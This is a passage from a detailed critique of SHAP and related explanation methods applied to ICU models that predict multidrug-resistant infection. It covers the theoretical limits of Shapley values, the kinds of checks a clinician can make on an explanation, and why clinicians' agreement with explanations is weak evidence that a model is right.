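| Ventilation | 0.20 | 0.092 |
| Sedation | Not included | 0.092 |
| MDR co-patient | 0.10 | 0.117 |

The MDR co-patient now ranks first. Its share rises because it adds 0.15 instead of 0.05 when it comes after ventilation or its copy, sedation, and this happens more often in a random order of three features than of two. Ventilation and sedation now have a combined share of 0.183, which is less than ventilation had before sedation was added.

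This matters for intensive care records because treatments tend to occur together. The model for carbapenem-resistant *Acinetobacter*, for example, includes both ventilation and days of ventilation, so its ranking may understate the overall contribution of breathing support. Researchers could score overlapping features as a group, but the ranking would then depend on how they chose the groups.

### Patients who could not exist

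To calculate v(S), a researcher needs the model's output when some features are unknown. A trained network can't usually leave an input out. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over patients who share the known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ],

where f is the model, X is a random patient and x_S is the set of known values for the patient in question. Few patients share many values, so this average is hard to estimate. Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose method, assumes that the features are independent of one another. It keeps the known values and fills in the rest from other patients, known as the background data.

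It also avoids trying every set of features. With 26 features there are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, sets. Kernel SHAP samples some of them, records the model's output for each, and fits the linear equation

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M,

in which zᵢ is 1 if feature i keeps its real value and 0 if a background value replaces it. In the fit, a set with k of the M real values has the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ],

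where C(M, k) is the number of sets of that size. With 26 features, a set containing one real value has a weight of about 0.04, while a set containing 13 has a weight of about one in 70 million. The fitted coefficients approximate the Shapley values. Since the method works from a sample, a second run may give slightly different credits.

When SHAP fills in values from other patients, it can create records that no real patient could have. Suppose a patient shares the unit with three others. SHAP might keep that number but take the count of co-patients on carbapenems from a record made in a busier week, when it was seven. The altered record then has three co-patients but seven co-patients on carbapenems. The network was not trained on any such record, so its output is close to arbitrary, but SHAP still includes that output in the average.

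Kumar and colleagues describe how this weakness can be exploited deliberately. Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated illegally against real people but behaved differently on the artificial records that Kernel SHAP generates, so the resulting explanations made the models look fair. The demonstration shows that the credit each input receives can depend heavily on how a model treats artificial records, though no one suggests that hospital researchers build deceptive models.

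Estimating the original average more carefully avoids the impossible records but causes a different problem. Suppose a model uses ventilation and ignores sedation, in a unit where patients always have both or neither. If SHAP fills in values independently, ventilation gets the whole credit of 0.15 and sedation gets zero, which matches what the model computes. If SHAP accounts for the link between the two, each gets 0.075, because anyone who knows that a patient is sedated also knows that the patient is ventilated. Some researchers want to give credit to features the model never uses, because this can expose a stand-in for a sensitive characteristic. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Accounting for the link also requires estimating how all the features vary together, which is difficult with a few hundred MDR patients.

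The background data also set the baseline. If the background average is 0.20, the credits for a prediction of 0.50 must add up to 0.30. If the background comes from a training set that researchers have balanced to contain equal numbers of MDR and other patients, its average might be 0.50, and the credits for the same prediction would add up to zero. Neither set of credits is wrong, since each compares the patient with a different group, but a clinician needs to know which group it is. A doctor is also more likely to wonder why a patient's risk is higher than yesterday's, or higher than that of the patient in the next bed, than why it differs from the average for the whole unit.

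### The SHAP ranking of 2022

In 2022 Martínez-Agüero and colleagues applied SHAP to an LSTM network that used five-day windows and the 26 features chosen by vote. This version had a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 71%, so the SHAP values explain the predictions of a model that missed about two in five MDR patients.

The paper gives two slightly different rankings. In the plot, the five most important features are ventilation, antifungals, "Others" (antibiotics outside the named families), the number of MDR co-patients, and fourth-generation cephalosporins. The text lists the same features, except that first-generation cephalosporins replace "Others" and co-patients taking glycopeptides replace fourth-generation cephalosporins. These two replacements are sixth and tenth in the plot. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

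The plot understates each feature's total contribution because the group calculated a credit for each day of the window and then took the average. The plot's scale runs from about −0.04 to 0.08, so even the strongest feature appears to move a patient's risk by no more than about eight percentage points. Shapley values add up to the prediction only if all of them are included, so a feature with an average of 0.08 over five days would have contributed 0.40 in total.

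The averages also hide when a feature mattered. Suppose ventilation has credits of 0.10 on each of the first two days, 0 on the third, and −0.10 on each of the last two. Its average is zero, the same as for a feature the network does not use. A clinician looking at the plot would miss the change over time, and the recurrent network was used to capture such changes.

Martínez-Agüero and colleagues report that first-generation cephalosporins lowered the predicted risk of MDR. They say these drugs are well known to have this effect in patients, and that the SHAP results reflect it. But the SHAP values show only that the network associates the drugs with the absence of MDR. The 2022 window rule could have created that association if doctors tend to give these drugs early in a stay, which is plausible because surgeons often use them to prevent wound infections. SHAP can't distinguish this from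 a protective effect, because it would describe the network correctly in both cases.

The group also explained predictions for four individual patients, two with MDR and two without, using networks with windows of three, four, five and six days. Ten of these 16 predictions were correct. The five-day network, for example, misclassified a patient without MDR who had stayed longer than five days. SHAP assigned credits for wrong and right predictions alike, because the credits have to add up to the output whether or not it is correct. A complete and sensible-looking breakdown is therefore no reason to trust a prediction more.

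### Explaining a whole stay

Ordinary Kernel SHAP explains a recurrent network's prediction by changing only the latest day's values, leaving the network's memory of earlier days as it was. If a patient took carbapenems for a week and stopped yesterday, the drug could strongly affect today's prediction through that memory, but the explanation would attribute none of the prediction to it. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) note in *TimeSHAP* that an earlier study of deaths in intensive care used Kernel SHAP in this way.

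One alternative is to treat the memory as a single extra feature, but this gives one credit to the patient's entire past. Bento and colleagues instead change the whole sequence and run the network again from the start. They take the patient's grid X and a background grid B that contains the average value of each feature. To explain the time steps, they calculate

h(z) = XD + B(I − D),

where D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that switches each column on or off, and I is the identity matrix. A column that is on keeps the patient's values, and a column that is off takes the average ones. To explain the features, they do the same with rows.

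For a patient on a ventilator for the last two days of a three-day stay, the ventilator row is 0, 1, 1. If the average value is 0.4, switching off day 3 by replacing its value with the average gives 0, 1, 0.4. The data record ventilation only as yes or no, so this method creates impossible records too.

TimeSHAP can also give credit to one feature on one day, but this creates far more combinations. The basic Fuenlabrada set has 49 features over seven days, which makes 343 cells, one for each feature on each day, and 2³⁴³ combinations. To reduce this number, Bento and colleagues first find the most important features and days, then give separate credits only to the cells where these cross and combine the rest into groups. A single dose of a drug that the patient otherwise didn't take could end up in one of those groups, even if it mattered to the prediction.

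Bento and colleagues built TimeSHAP to explain a GRU that detects bank account takeovers. In the flagged cases, they could combine about 90% of the sequence into one group because the older events had almost no effect. The explanations also attributed more of the prediction than expected to the client's age, which suggested possible bias. A separate audit then confirmed that the network raised more false alarms for older clients.

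### IT-SHAP and its results

In July 2024 Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues adapted TimeSHAP for their own GRU, which predicts a risk for every day of a stay. Their version, Irregular Time SHAP or IT-SHAP, explains each day's output using only the days up to that point. For the prediction on day t, it calculates

h(z, t) = (X₁:ₜ ⊙ M₁:ₜ) D + B₁:ₜ (I − D).

The subscript 1:t means the first t columns, and M is the mask that marks which values exist. The explanation for the day 4 prediction is therefore based on days 1 to 4, and a patient who left on day 6 has no explanation for day 7.

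The published formula switches whole days on and off, so by itself it gives one credit value per day, but the paper's heatmaps show a value for each feature on each day. The group may have repeated the calculation for features, as TimeSHAP allows, but the paper doesn't describe this step. A bright cell for a *Staphylococcus* culture on day 3 could therefore mean that a culture on day 3 affected a prediction, or that a culture at any time up to day 3 affected the prediction for that day. A doctor would need to know which meaning is correct to work out when a patient became high-risk.

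Earlier non-resistant cultures ranked highest. Among MDR patients, the main features were cultures of *Staphylococcus* and *Pseudomonas* in the first days of the stay. Sulfonamides, a family of antibiotics, had a slight effect early on, and Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues identify no other significant contribution. Insulin and changes in the patient's position in bed had no apparent effect on the prediction. Ventilation ranked first in 2022 but isn't among the leading features here. However, the 2022 network had no information about earlier cultures.

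Among patients without MDR, the leading feature was an earlier culture of bacteria outside the six groups that can become MDR. The researchers interpret this as a sign that a patient won't develop MDR. *Staphylococcus* and *Pseudomonas* cultures, liver failure and multiple organ failure were also relevant for these patients.

In the paper's guide to the credits, a negative value indicates either "irrelevance or contribution to the non-MDR class", which makes these results harder to interpret. In a Shapley explanation, a feature that never changes the output has a value of zero, and a negative value means that the feature lowered the output. A reader who follows the guide could dismiss a feature that had strongly reduced a patient's predicted risk.

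Many of the explained outputs are also for days after an MDR patient's positive culture, so the credit given to each input partly reflects how the network identifies cases already confirmed by culture. Separate heatmaps for the days before the culture would show which inputs drive its forecasts.

Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues use their explanations to recommend isolating patients who arrive with a non-resistant *Staphylococcus* or *Pseudomonas*, because these bacteria could become multidrug-resistant. They also suggest that patients with other non-resistant bacteria can share space with other patients, because their microbe "would not develop resistance over time".

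The second recommendation is riskier, and the credits don't support it. A negative credit means the culture lowered the output of a network that misses about a third of the positive days. It doesn't show what will happen to the bacteria. The patient could also catch a different microbe from someone else in the unit, one that is already MDR. To justify relaxing precautions, the hospital would need to follow such patients and count how many later had an MDR culture.

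### Smoothing a value or adding noise

The Fuenlabrada group has also used two methods that don't calculate Shapley values. In February 2024, Martínez-Agüero and colleagues applied both methods to their multimodal network with all the features, before they reduced it to six variables.

Dynamask replaces a value with a blend of itself and its recent average:

new value = m · x + (1 − m) · μ,

where x is the value of a feature on a given day and μ is its average over that day and a few days before. The method learns a number m between 0 and 1 for each feature and day. It tries to leave the network's output unchanged while keeping most of the m values near zero. An m close to 1 means that the network needs the exact value, and an m close to 0 means that the recent average would do just as well.

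Dynamask compares a patient's values with that patient's own recent average. This avoids substituting other patients' values, but it makes the method better at detecting changes in treatment than the effect of a steady one. If a patient has been on a ventilator all week, today's value and the recent average are both 1, so blending them gives 1 whatever m is. Dynamask then has no basis for marking ventilation as important, even if the network relies on it heavily. The first day has the same problem because there are no earlier days to average.

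Ventilation and the number of MDR co-patients scored highly, as did carbapenems, earlier non-MDR cultures and the total number of co-patients. A variable that stays constant throughout a patient's stay can't score highly, so ventilation's score probably comes from patients who went onto or came off the ventilator during their stay.

Time perturbation looks for the days that matter most. The researchers add random noise to every feature on one day, for all the validation patients, and measure how much worse the network performs. They then repeat this for each of the other days. On a scale where the most important day scores 1, the results were:

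| Day of the stay | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.38 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 14 | 0.41 |
| Mean of the other days | 0.14 |

Martínez-Agüero and colleagues conclude that the first days of the stay are the most relevant, and note that many patients develop resistance within 72 hours. Later days probably score lower partly because fewer patients have data for them. Many stays are much shorter than 10 days, and noise in the day 10 data can affect only the patients whose records last that long. Day 10 could be very important for those patients and still have a low score across the whole group. The researchers could separate these effects by calculating each day's score using only the patients who had data for that day.

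Day 14 probably stands out because it is the last day the network receives for long stays, and the network makes its prediction on the last day. The group tried longer windows and concluded that they wouldn't help.

### What exact credits can get wrong

Better estimates would solve some of these problems. Others would remain even if researchers could calculate every Shapley value exactly.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features guarantees a prediction if, with their values fixed, the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee, and irrelevant otherwise.

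An invented model with four yes-or-no features shows how the two can disagree. It predicts MDR only if the patient has taken a carbapenem and has had exactly two of three other treatments: ventilation, sedation and tube feeding. For a patient who has had all four, the model predicts no MDR, because it requires exactly two of the other treatments and the patient has had three. With those three fixed, the prediction would be the same with or without the carbapenem, so the carbapenem is irrelevant. Each of the others is relevant, because removing any one of them would change the prediction to MDR.

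If all 16 combinations of the four features are equally common, the exact Shapley values are:

| Feature | Relevant to the prediction | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Carbapenem | No | +0.17 |
| Ventilation | Yes | −0.12 |
| Sedation | Yes | −0.12 |
| Tube feeding | Yes | −0.12 |

The carbapenem has the largest value, although it is the only irrelevant feature. A clinician who wanted to know what the prediction depended on would look at it first, but stopping the drug would not change the prediction.

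*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of features, there are yes-or-no models in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. It does not establish how common such models are. The example above uses a rule that no hospital would design, and a network trained on real patients may seldom behave like it.

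The Shapley values in the table can reasonably be defended as measures of how much each feature matters on average, when some or all of the others may be unknown. If nothing else is known about the patient, learning that they received a carbapenem raises the chance of an MDR prediction from 3 in 16 to 3 in 8, although the drug makes no difference once the other three features are known. The credit given to the carbapenem becomes misleading when a clinician takes it to mean that this patient's prediction would have been different without the drug.

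Kumar and colleagues identify a similar problem with models that multiply features. Suppose a model's output is the product of two independent features, each with an average of zero, as they have after the usual rescaling. If a patient's values are 3 and 0.5, the output is 1.5 and each feature gets a credit of 0.75, although the first is much further from its average. The credits would be equal for any pair of values. An equation found by symbolic regression could easily contain such a product, and the equation would be more informative than its SHAP values.

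Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether credits can show how a prediction would respond to a change. Their result covers methods with two properties: the credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the background average, and, if the model is a sum of separate effects, each feature's credit depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, another common method for neural networks.

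Bilodeau and colleagues treat the person reading the explanation like a diagnostic test, with a sensitivity and a specificity for deciding from the credits whether a model's output would rise or fall. They prove that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no way of reading the credits can guarantee a better result than random guessing.

Two invented models predict risk from one feature, the number of MDR co-patients. The background patients have none or one, and both models give them an average risk of 0.20. Both models predict 0.40 for a patient with three MDR co-patients, so the feature's credit is +0.20 in each. With a fourth MDR co-patient, the first model's predicted risk rises to 0.50 and the second's falls to 0.30. The credit at three doesn't reflect this difference because it only compares the patient with the background. Similarly, a credit of zero doesn't show that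 a model ignores a feature.

The theorem assumes that a feature can vary continuously around the patient's value, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that similar results hold for features with more than a few distinct values. It therefore applies more naturally to age or a severity score than to the yes-or-no antibiotic rows at Fuenlabrada. It also concerns what the credits can guarantee across all models of a certain kind, so SHAP might still work well for a particular network. But in experiments with eight standard datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, not only in the worst cases.

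Linear models are an exception. If the features are independent, each credit is

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − average of xᵢ),

where wᵢ is the feature's coefficient. Anyone who knows the patient's value and the average can recover the coefficient, and with it the effect of any change, as long as the patient's value differs from the average. A clinician could also read the coefficients of such a model directly, without SHAP.

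For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. To find out how the Fuenlabrada network would respond to another MDR co-patient, a researcher could enter a patient's record with three MDR co-patients, then with four, and compare the outputs. The researcher would still have to keep the altered record realistic, for example by setting the total number of co-patients to at least four. A clinician could check this single record by eye, but could not check the thousands of altered records behind a SHAP plot.

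## What a clinician can verify from an explanation

A doctor at the bedside can check parts of an explanation using the patient's chart, what they see in the rest of the unit, and some knowledge of what tends to precede a resistant infection, even though they usually can't rerun the model. They can start by checking whether the explanation fits the established risk factors.

### The established risk factors

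Five risk factors for resistance recur in studies of intensive care: earlier antibiotics, invasive devices, a long stay, known carriage of a resistant microbe, and carriers nearby. The evidence for them is uneven and nearly all observational. Very ill patients receive more treatment of every kind, which can make several treatments look dangerous at once.

Known carriage of resistant bacteria has some of the strongest support as a predictor. *Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance*, a 2023 review, cites a case-control study of patients who carried multidrug-resistant gram-negative bacteria (a large group that includes *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*) on admission. Earlier carriage multiplied the odds of carriage on admission by 5.34 (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 16.60). The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Heath, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Gut colonization with multidrug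 resistant organisms in the intensive care unit*, note that gut carriage often precedes infection. However, their systematic review measures how often patients acquire these organisms in the unit, not how much carriage raises the risk of infection.

*Risk factors for acquiring Acinetobacter baumannii infection in the intensive care unit*, a study from a Moroccan hospital, found that infection was independently associated with more than four days of empirical antibiotic treatment, with the carbapenem imipenem, and with colistin. It notes that the risk factors other studies report most often are previous use of carbapenems and of antibiotics in general. Selection of resistant bacteria would explain these associations, but doctors also give colistin because they suspect resistance, which may explain part of its association with infection.

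The Moroccan study also found a higher risk with central venous catheters and with a week or more of ventilation. *Risk predict model using multi-drug resistant organism infection from Neuro-ICU patients* (Jiang, Pu and Huang, 2023) reports a link between breathing tubes and MDR infection, which 131 of its 297 patients had.

Length of stay is harder to interpret. A longer stay gives a patient more time to be exposed to a resistant microbe, but an infection also lengthens the stay. *Pathogen characteristics and pre-index clinical factors associated with multidrug-resistant organism infections* (Ma and Chen, 2026) limits this problem by analysing only factors from before a reference date. Time in hospital before admission also matters. In the case-control study, each hospital day in the previous year multiplied the odds by 1.01, so 30 days would multiply them by about 1.35.

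Evidence linking nearby carriers to a patient's risk of acquiring resistant bacteria varies by organism. The American study by Sagers and colleagues linked colonisation pressure to acquiring resistant *Pseudomonas* but not to acquiring vancomycin-resistant enterococci.

A doctor also has to check that a list of risk factors is for the right outcome. *Analysis of the etiological characteristics of multidrug-resistant organisms and prognostic factors* gives two lists. One, taken from earlier work, covers risk factors for resistant *Acinetobacter* infection, including reintubation and colonisation. The other contains the study's own six predictors of survival to 28 days. Long stays and prolonged ventilation are on both lists, but heart disease is only on the second, so it would be a mistake to cite that list to support a prediction of multidrug resistance that relies on heart disease.

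### Whether the inputs are true of this patient

The simplest check is to compare the explanation's inputs with the patient's chart. If an explanation lists a carbapenem on day 3 as a factor in the prediction, the drug chart should show one on that day. This can catch a wrong patient, a missing entry or a drug that was ordered but never given.

To verify an explanation, a doctor needs the dates, units and coding rules. In the July 2024 data from Fuenlabrada, a day runs from 8 a.m. to 8 a.m., so a dose at 6 a.m. on Tuesday belongs to Monday. Sedation counts only if it lasted more than six hours that day. A patient sedated for five hours therefore has a 0, which a doctor might mistake for an error. In the 2022 data, any time on a ventilator makes the whole day a 1.

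The screen also has to show the original values, because a doctor can't compare rescaled ones with the chart. Martínez-Agüero and colleagues rescaled every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before training their networks. If 40% of the ventilator entries were for days on the ventilator, the network would receive 1.22 for each of those days and −0.82 for each day off it.

Checking the co-patient features takes more work. The doctor needs to know which patients were in the unit each day, which of them had MDR bacteria, and whether the model counts those patients from the day the sample was taken or the day the result came back.

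### Whether the factors are known risks that point the right way

A clinician can compare the factors named in an explanation with the established risk factors in a few seconds. Ventilation and MDR co-patients, which rank high in several Fuenlabrada analyses, clearly match. Antifungals, which rank second in the 2022 SHAP plot, are less clear because they don't act on bacteria. A clinician could reasonably suppose that they are a sign of a long and complicated illness, but this is a guess about why the model uses them.

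To check whether a factor raises or lowers the predicted risk, a doctor needs an explanation with a plus or minus sign. A heatmap of attention weights doesn't provide one. The sign is most useful when the evidence clearly points one way. For example, a doctor would expect a higher predicted risk after two weeks of carbapenems, so a lower one, as Zhao and colleagues reported for their example patient, is a reason to ask questions.

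In other cases, there is no agreed answer to check the explanation against. The 2022 network associates first-generation cephalosporins with a lower risk of resistance, and its developers call this effect well known. But the literature generally finds that previous antibiotic use raises the risk. A doctor could defend either direction for these drugs, so the direction of the association isn't evidence for or against the model.

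The number of MDR co-patients has a similar problem. The model receives only a total, although the evidence for a higher risk differs by organism. A doctor has less reason to expect a higher risk if all three carriers in the unit have vancomycin-resistant enterococci than if all three have resistant *Pseudomonas*, but the explanation would be the same in both cases.

### What the doctor knows and the model does not

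An explanation can attribute a prediction only to the model's inputs, so it omits any fact the model wasn't given. To notice such an omission, the doctor needs the full list of features as well as the few that the explanation highlights.

| Established risk | In the basic Fuenlabrada set | What a doctor may also know |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier antibiotics | Drug families given in the unit, by day | Drugs from the ward, another hospital or home |
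| Invasive devices | Ventilation | Central lines, urinary catheters, drains |
| Long stay | Days in the unit, up to the window's limit | Weeks already spent in hospital |
| Known carriage | Not included | An old positive swab or a transfer letter |
| Carriers nearby | Number of MDR co-patients | Which microbes they carry and who shares their nurses |

In July 2024, Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues left out data from before patients entered intensive care because they considered those events less relevant to care and to the spread of microbes in the unit. That may be a fair choice for studying transmission, but it is a serious omission for a patient who arrives from a hospital with an outbreak. A year later, Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues proposed adding earlier antibiotic exposure in future work.

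The February 2024 study by Martínez-Agüero and colleagues included a partial substitute, the clinical unit that sent the patient, among its eight admission variables. But their best network uses only three of these variables, which are age, the severity score and the year of admission. It therefore gives the same prediction for two patients with the same three values and the same daily series, even if one came from the emergency department and the other from a ward full of carriers.

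A doctor who finds such a gap knows which way to adjust the prediction but not how far. If the model gives a well-calibrated risk of 15% and the patient carried an MDR microbe last year, applying the odds ratio of 5.34 would raise the risk to 49%, but the ends of its confidence interval give 21% and 75%. This range is only a rough guide, because the study concerned carriage on admission. The prediction may also already include part of the effect through the severity score, since former carriers are often sicker.

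Doctors still contribute more to this check than to any other, because they may have information that is missing from the model's data. The check also doesn't depend on the quality of the explanation, since a plain list of inputs would work just as well.

### A counterfactual from the 2022 study

A counterfactual describes a change to the model's input that would have reversed its prediction. To judge one, a clinician needs to know what the changed input measures and whether the change could happen in a real patient. Confirming that the prediction would change requires running the model again.

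The 2022 study includes a computer-generated explanation for a patient who had a first MDR culture after less than five days in the unit. According to the explanation, the patient is classified as MDR because the standard deviation of the number of MDR co-patients is "big", and would have been classified as non-MDR if the standard deviation had been smaller, at 0.345.

The paper doesn't give this patient's daily counts, so suppose they were 2, 2 and 3 over three days. A doctor who worked out the standard deviation by hand would get 0.47. But the model used five-day windows, with zeros added at the start for shorter stays. If the software added the zeros before calculating, the series was 0, 0, 2, 2, 3 and the standard deviation was 1.2. The doctor's result would then differ from the model's input, even though both were calculated from the same daily counts.

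The value of 0.345 is stranger, because the standard deviation of daily patient counts over five days can't equal it. Counts are whole numbers, so the smallest possible variation is one day that differs from the rest by one patient, which gives a standard deviation of 0.40. The only possible value below that is zero. If a patient's series begins with added zeros, the standard deviation can be zero only if there were no MDR co-patients on any day. For such a patient, the text means only that they shared the unit with somebody who had MDR bacteria, which a doctor could have confirmed in a minute.

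The software may instead have rescaled the variable, in which case 0.345 isn't a number of patients. The doctor can't tell which reading is right.

The rule's direction is also questionable, because it uses the variation in the number of carriers rather than the number itself. If two of three MDR co-patients leave after the second of five days, the standard deviation is 0.98, but if all three stay, it is zero. The departures could therefore move the patient towards an MDR classification even though fewer carriers are nearby.

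| Part of the explanation | Can a bedside doctor confirm it? |
|---|---|
| The patient shared the unit with MDR patients | Yes, from the unit's records |
| Carriers nearby are a known risk | Yes, for some organisms |
| The number of carriers varied | Yes, but the doctor's figure may differ from the model's |
| The variation was "big" | No, without the scale and the boundaries of the term |
| A value of 0.345 would reverse the answer | No, without running the model |
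| The patient has an MDR microbe | Not until the antibiogram arrives |

The text also describes only the fuzzy rules, which are a separate model from the study's neural network. Both models predicted MDR for this patient. For another patient, who didn't have MDR and stayed longer than five days, the rules correctly predicted no MDR, but the five-day network predicted MDR. In that case, a doctor who took the text as an explanation of the network's prediction would have been reading reasons for the opposite prediction.

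### What no bedside explanation displays

A list of a patient's risk factors can't contain everything a doctor needs to judge a prediction, because some of that information isn't about the patient.

A clinician can't tell from an explanation whether a drug has a real effect or only looks risky because of how the researchers defined the training windows. If the window rule made carbapenems look risky, the explanation will attribute risk to them just as it would if the effect were real.

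The explanations also don't show calibration, meaning how closely the predicted probabilities match patients' true risk. In the 2022 plot that explains the five-day network's predictions for four patients, the scale runs only from about 50% to 56%. The researchers trained this network on equal numbers of MDR and other patients, but only about 14% of the patients in their data had MDR. If the network was otherwise well calibrated, an output of 50% means a true risk of about 14%, and an output of 56% means about 17%. The widely spread coloured lines make the four patients look very different, but the differences in risk may be too small to affect any decision.

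Nor can a doctor see whether the explanation is faithful, since that takes a test of the model itself.

Finally, an explanation doesn't show how well the model works for similar patients. In July 2024, Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues found that their network's specificity fell as stays went on, so patients without MDR were more likely to set off a false alarm late in a stay than early. A heatmap on day 12 doesn't show this decline. A hospital could print the model's accuracy for similar patients beside each prediction, but that figure would come from earlier patients' results, not from the explanation.

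### How clinicians took part at Fuenlabrada

The Fuenlabrada papers often mention that clinicians supported or validated their results. They describe this involvement only briefly.

| Paper | Clinicians mentioned | What they did | What the paper concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Agüero and colleagues, 2022 | "Clinicians", number not given | Reviewed the selected features and the explanations, and advised on the design | They were satisfied and trusted the results more |
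| Martínez-Agüero and colleagues, February 2024 | The hospital's intensive care staff, number not given | Guided the choice of admission variables and judged some selected features | The findings agree with the literature |
| Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues, July 2024 | One specialised clinician, and "clinical experts" | Helped to develop the conclusions and endorsed them | Attention fits clinical knowledge better than the other methods |
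| Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues, 2025 | "Clinical experts", number not given | Chose which patient maps and background variables to examine | The results confirm earlier findings and add new ones |

None of the four papers reports what questions the clinicians answered, how they recorded their judgements, or whether they disagreed. None has a comparison group, such as clinicians who saw the predictions without explanations, although controlled experiments with doctors include one.

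It is also unclear how independent the clinicians were. Joaquín Álvarez-Rodríguez, of the hospital's intensive care department, is a co-author of all four papers, which don't specify whether he was among those consulted. The July 2024 paper states that a clinician "supported and developed" its interpretations. Someone who helps write a conclusion can make it more medically sensible but can't check it independently.

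The strongest claim, made in a 2022 paper, is that clinicians trusted the results more once the pictures and texts had helped them understand the model's output. The paper gives no measure of trust before or after. Even if trust did rise, the increase may not have been justified, because the texts came from rules with a ROC AUC of only 57%.

Clinicians seem to have contributed more to the design than to the testing. They helped define what "small" and "big" mean for each feature in the fuzzy rules, and they preferred short windows because longer ones were harder to justify clinically. They also considered zero padding the simplest way to explain missing days, and the researchers used it for the rules. However, the padding may be why a doctor who counts the MDR co-patients by hand can't reproduce the number in the generated text.

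## Why agreement with clinical knowledge is not enough

The clinicians who reviewed the Fuenlabrada explanations found them sensible. Their approval would be strong evidence for the models if they would have rejected a bad model's explanations. Several published cases suggest that clinicians would often accept them, because they can use medical knowledge to explain a wide range of findings, including opposite ones.

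### Opposite signs from one database

Two papers published ten days apart in August 2026 reported opposite results for the same blood tests. Yang and colleagues found that higher haemoglobin lowered their model's predicted risk of MDR infection, and that higher blood urea nitrogen, a sign of poor kidney function, raised it. In *Development and internal-external validation of a machine learning-based risk prediction model*, Xu, Gu and colleagues found the reverse in ventilated patients with chronic lung disease. Both groups used SHAP and trained their models on records from the same Boston hospital.

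| | Xu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 477, ventilated, with chronic lung disease | 48,501 in general intensive care |
| Patients with MDR | About 74 | 2,711 |
| Model | k-nearest neighbours, which compares a patient with the most similar earlier ones | Random forest |
| ROC AUC (95% confidence interval) | 64.2% (51.8 to 76.6) | 78.4% (76.9 to 79.8) |
| ROC AUC on a second dataset | 63.9% (50.8 to 76.9), at a Chinese hospital | 77.8% (77.1 to 78.6), in an overlapping set of mostly older Boston records |
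| Higher haemoglobin | Raises the predicted risk | Lowers it |
| Higher urea nitrogen | Lowers the predicted risk | Raises it |

The figure of 74 follows from the error rates that Xu and colleagues publish. The same rates imply a test set of 191 patients, but they report 144.

Both results could be right. A long-term lack of oxygen makes the body produce more red blood cells, so high haemoglobin might indicate severe lung disease in one group of patients, while low haemoglobin indicates serious illness in the other. But the evidence for the lung disease result is weak. The model's confidence intervals reach almost down to 50%, so it may be barely better than guessing, and with so few MDR patients the directions of the associations could easily have arisen by chance. Yang and colleagues had over 30 times as many MDR patients, and the directions they found match the raw averages. Urea nitrogen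 averaged 31.8 in MDR patients and 23.3 in the others, while haemoglobin averaged 10.4 and 10.9 respectively.

Xu and colleagues say that their pattern also appeared at the Chinese hospital, where 17 of 371 patients had MDR, but the averages they publish mostly show the opposite. MDR patients there had slightly lower haemoglobin and higher urea, and of the five blood tests in the model, only creatinine differed in the direction the model predicts. None of the differences is statistically significant, so they don't refute the model. But Xu and colleagues wrongly take the lack of significant differences as further confirmation that the tests are independent predictors.

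A second type of model, a support vector machine, gave every test the same direction as the first model did. This shows that the directions don't depend on the algorithm. It doesn't rule out chance, because both models learned from the same patients and would pick up the same accidental pattern.

The one patient whose prediction they explain in detail was severely anaemic, with low values on all three measures of red blood cells:

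| Blood test | Value | SHAP credit |
|---|---|---|
| Red blood cell count | 2.47 | −0.082 |
| Haematocrit | 24.5 | −0.025 |
| Haemoglobin | 7.4 | +0.058 |
| Urea nitrogen | 56.7 | +0.021 |

According to these credits, the patient's anaemia lowered the predicted risk when measured by red cell count and raised it when measured by haemoglobin. The signs for haemoglobin and urea are also the opposite of those the paper reports for patients in general. The conflict may arise because SHAP divided the credit among three overlapping measures. Yang and colleagues avoided this particular problem by removing closely correlated variables before training.

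Each group gives medical reasons for the direction of its associations. Yang and colleagues write that waste products building up in kidney failure can weaken the immune system, and that kidney patients often need treatment through invasive lines. They add that poor kidney function reflects how ill a patient is. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that chronic kidney disease raises the odds of an MDR urinary infection by 78%, but call urea and creatinine "protective factors" in their own patients. They mention laboratory findings that suggest possible mechanisms, namely that urea breaks up bacterial biofilms and makes skin cells produce more antimicrobial peptides. For high haematocrit, they suggest that thicker blood and low oxygen could damage the airway lining and help resistant bacteria settle there. They describe this as consistent with earlier work linking anaemia to resistance, but anaemia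 means low haematocrit.

A doctor who read only one of these discussions would find a biological reason for whichever sign it reported. Enough is known about blood, kidneys and immunity for a determined reader to explain either sign, so a plausible mechanism is weak evidence that a model has the sign right.

### Several rankings, all of them acceptable

The Fuenlabrada analyses differ on which features matter. Ventilation came first in the 2022 SHAP ranking, and Martínez-Agüero and colleagues reported that the leading features matched clinicians' intuition. In February 2024, ventilation and MDR co-patients led, and the hospital's staff found the selected features consistent with the clinical literature. In July 2024, earlier non-resistant cultures led and ventilation was no longer prominent, and a specialised clinician supported the conclusions.

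These rankings don't directly contradict one another, because the models had different inputs, windows and labels. Each ranking could faithfully describe its own model. But clinicians accepted all of them, so a hospital deciding what to monitor can't use that acceptance to choose among them.

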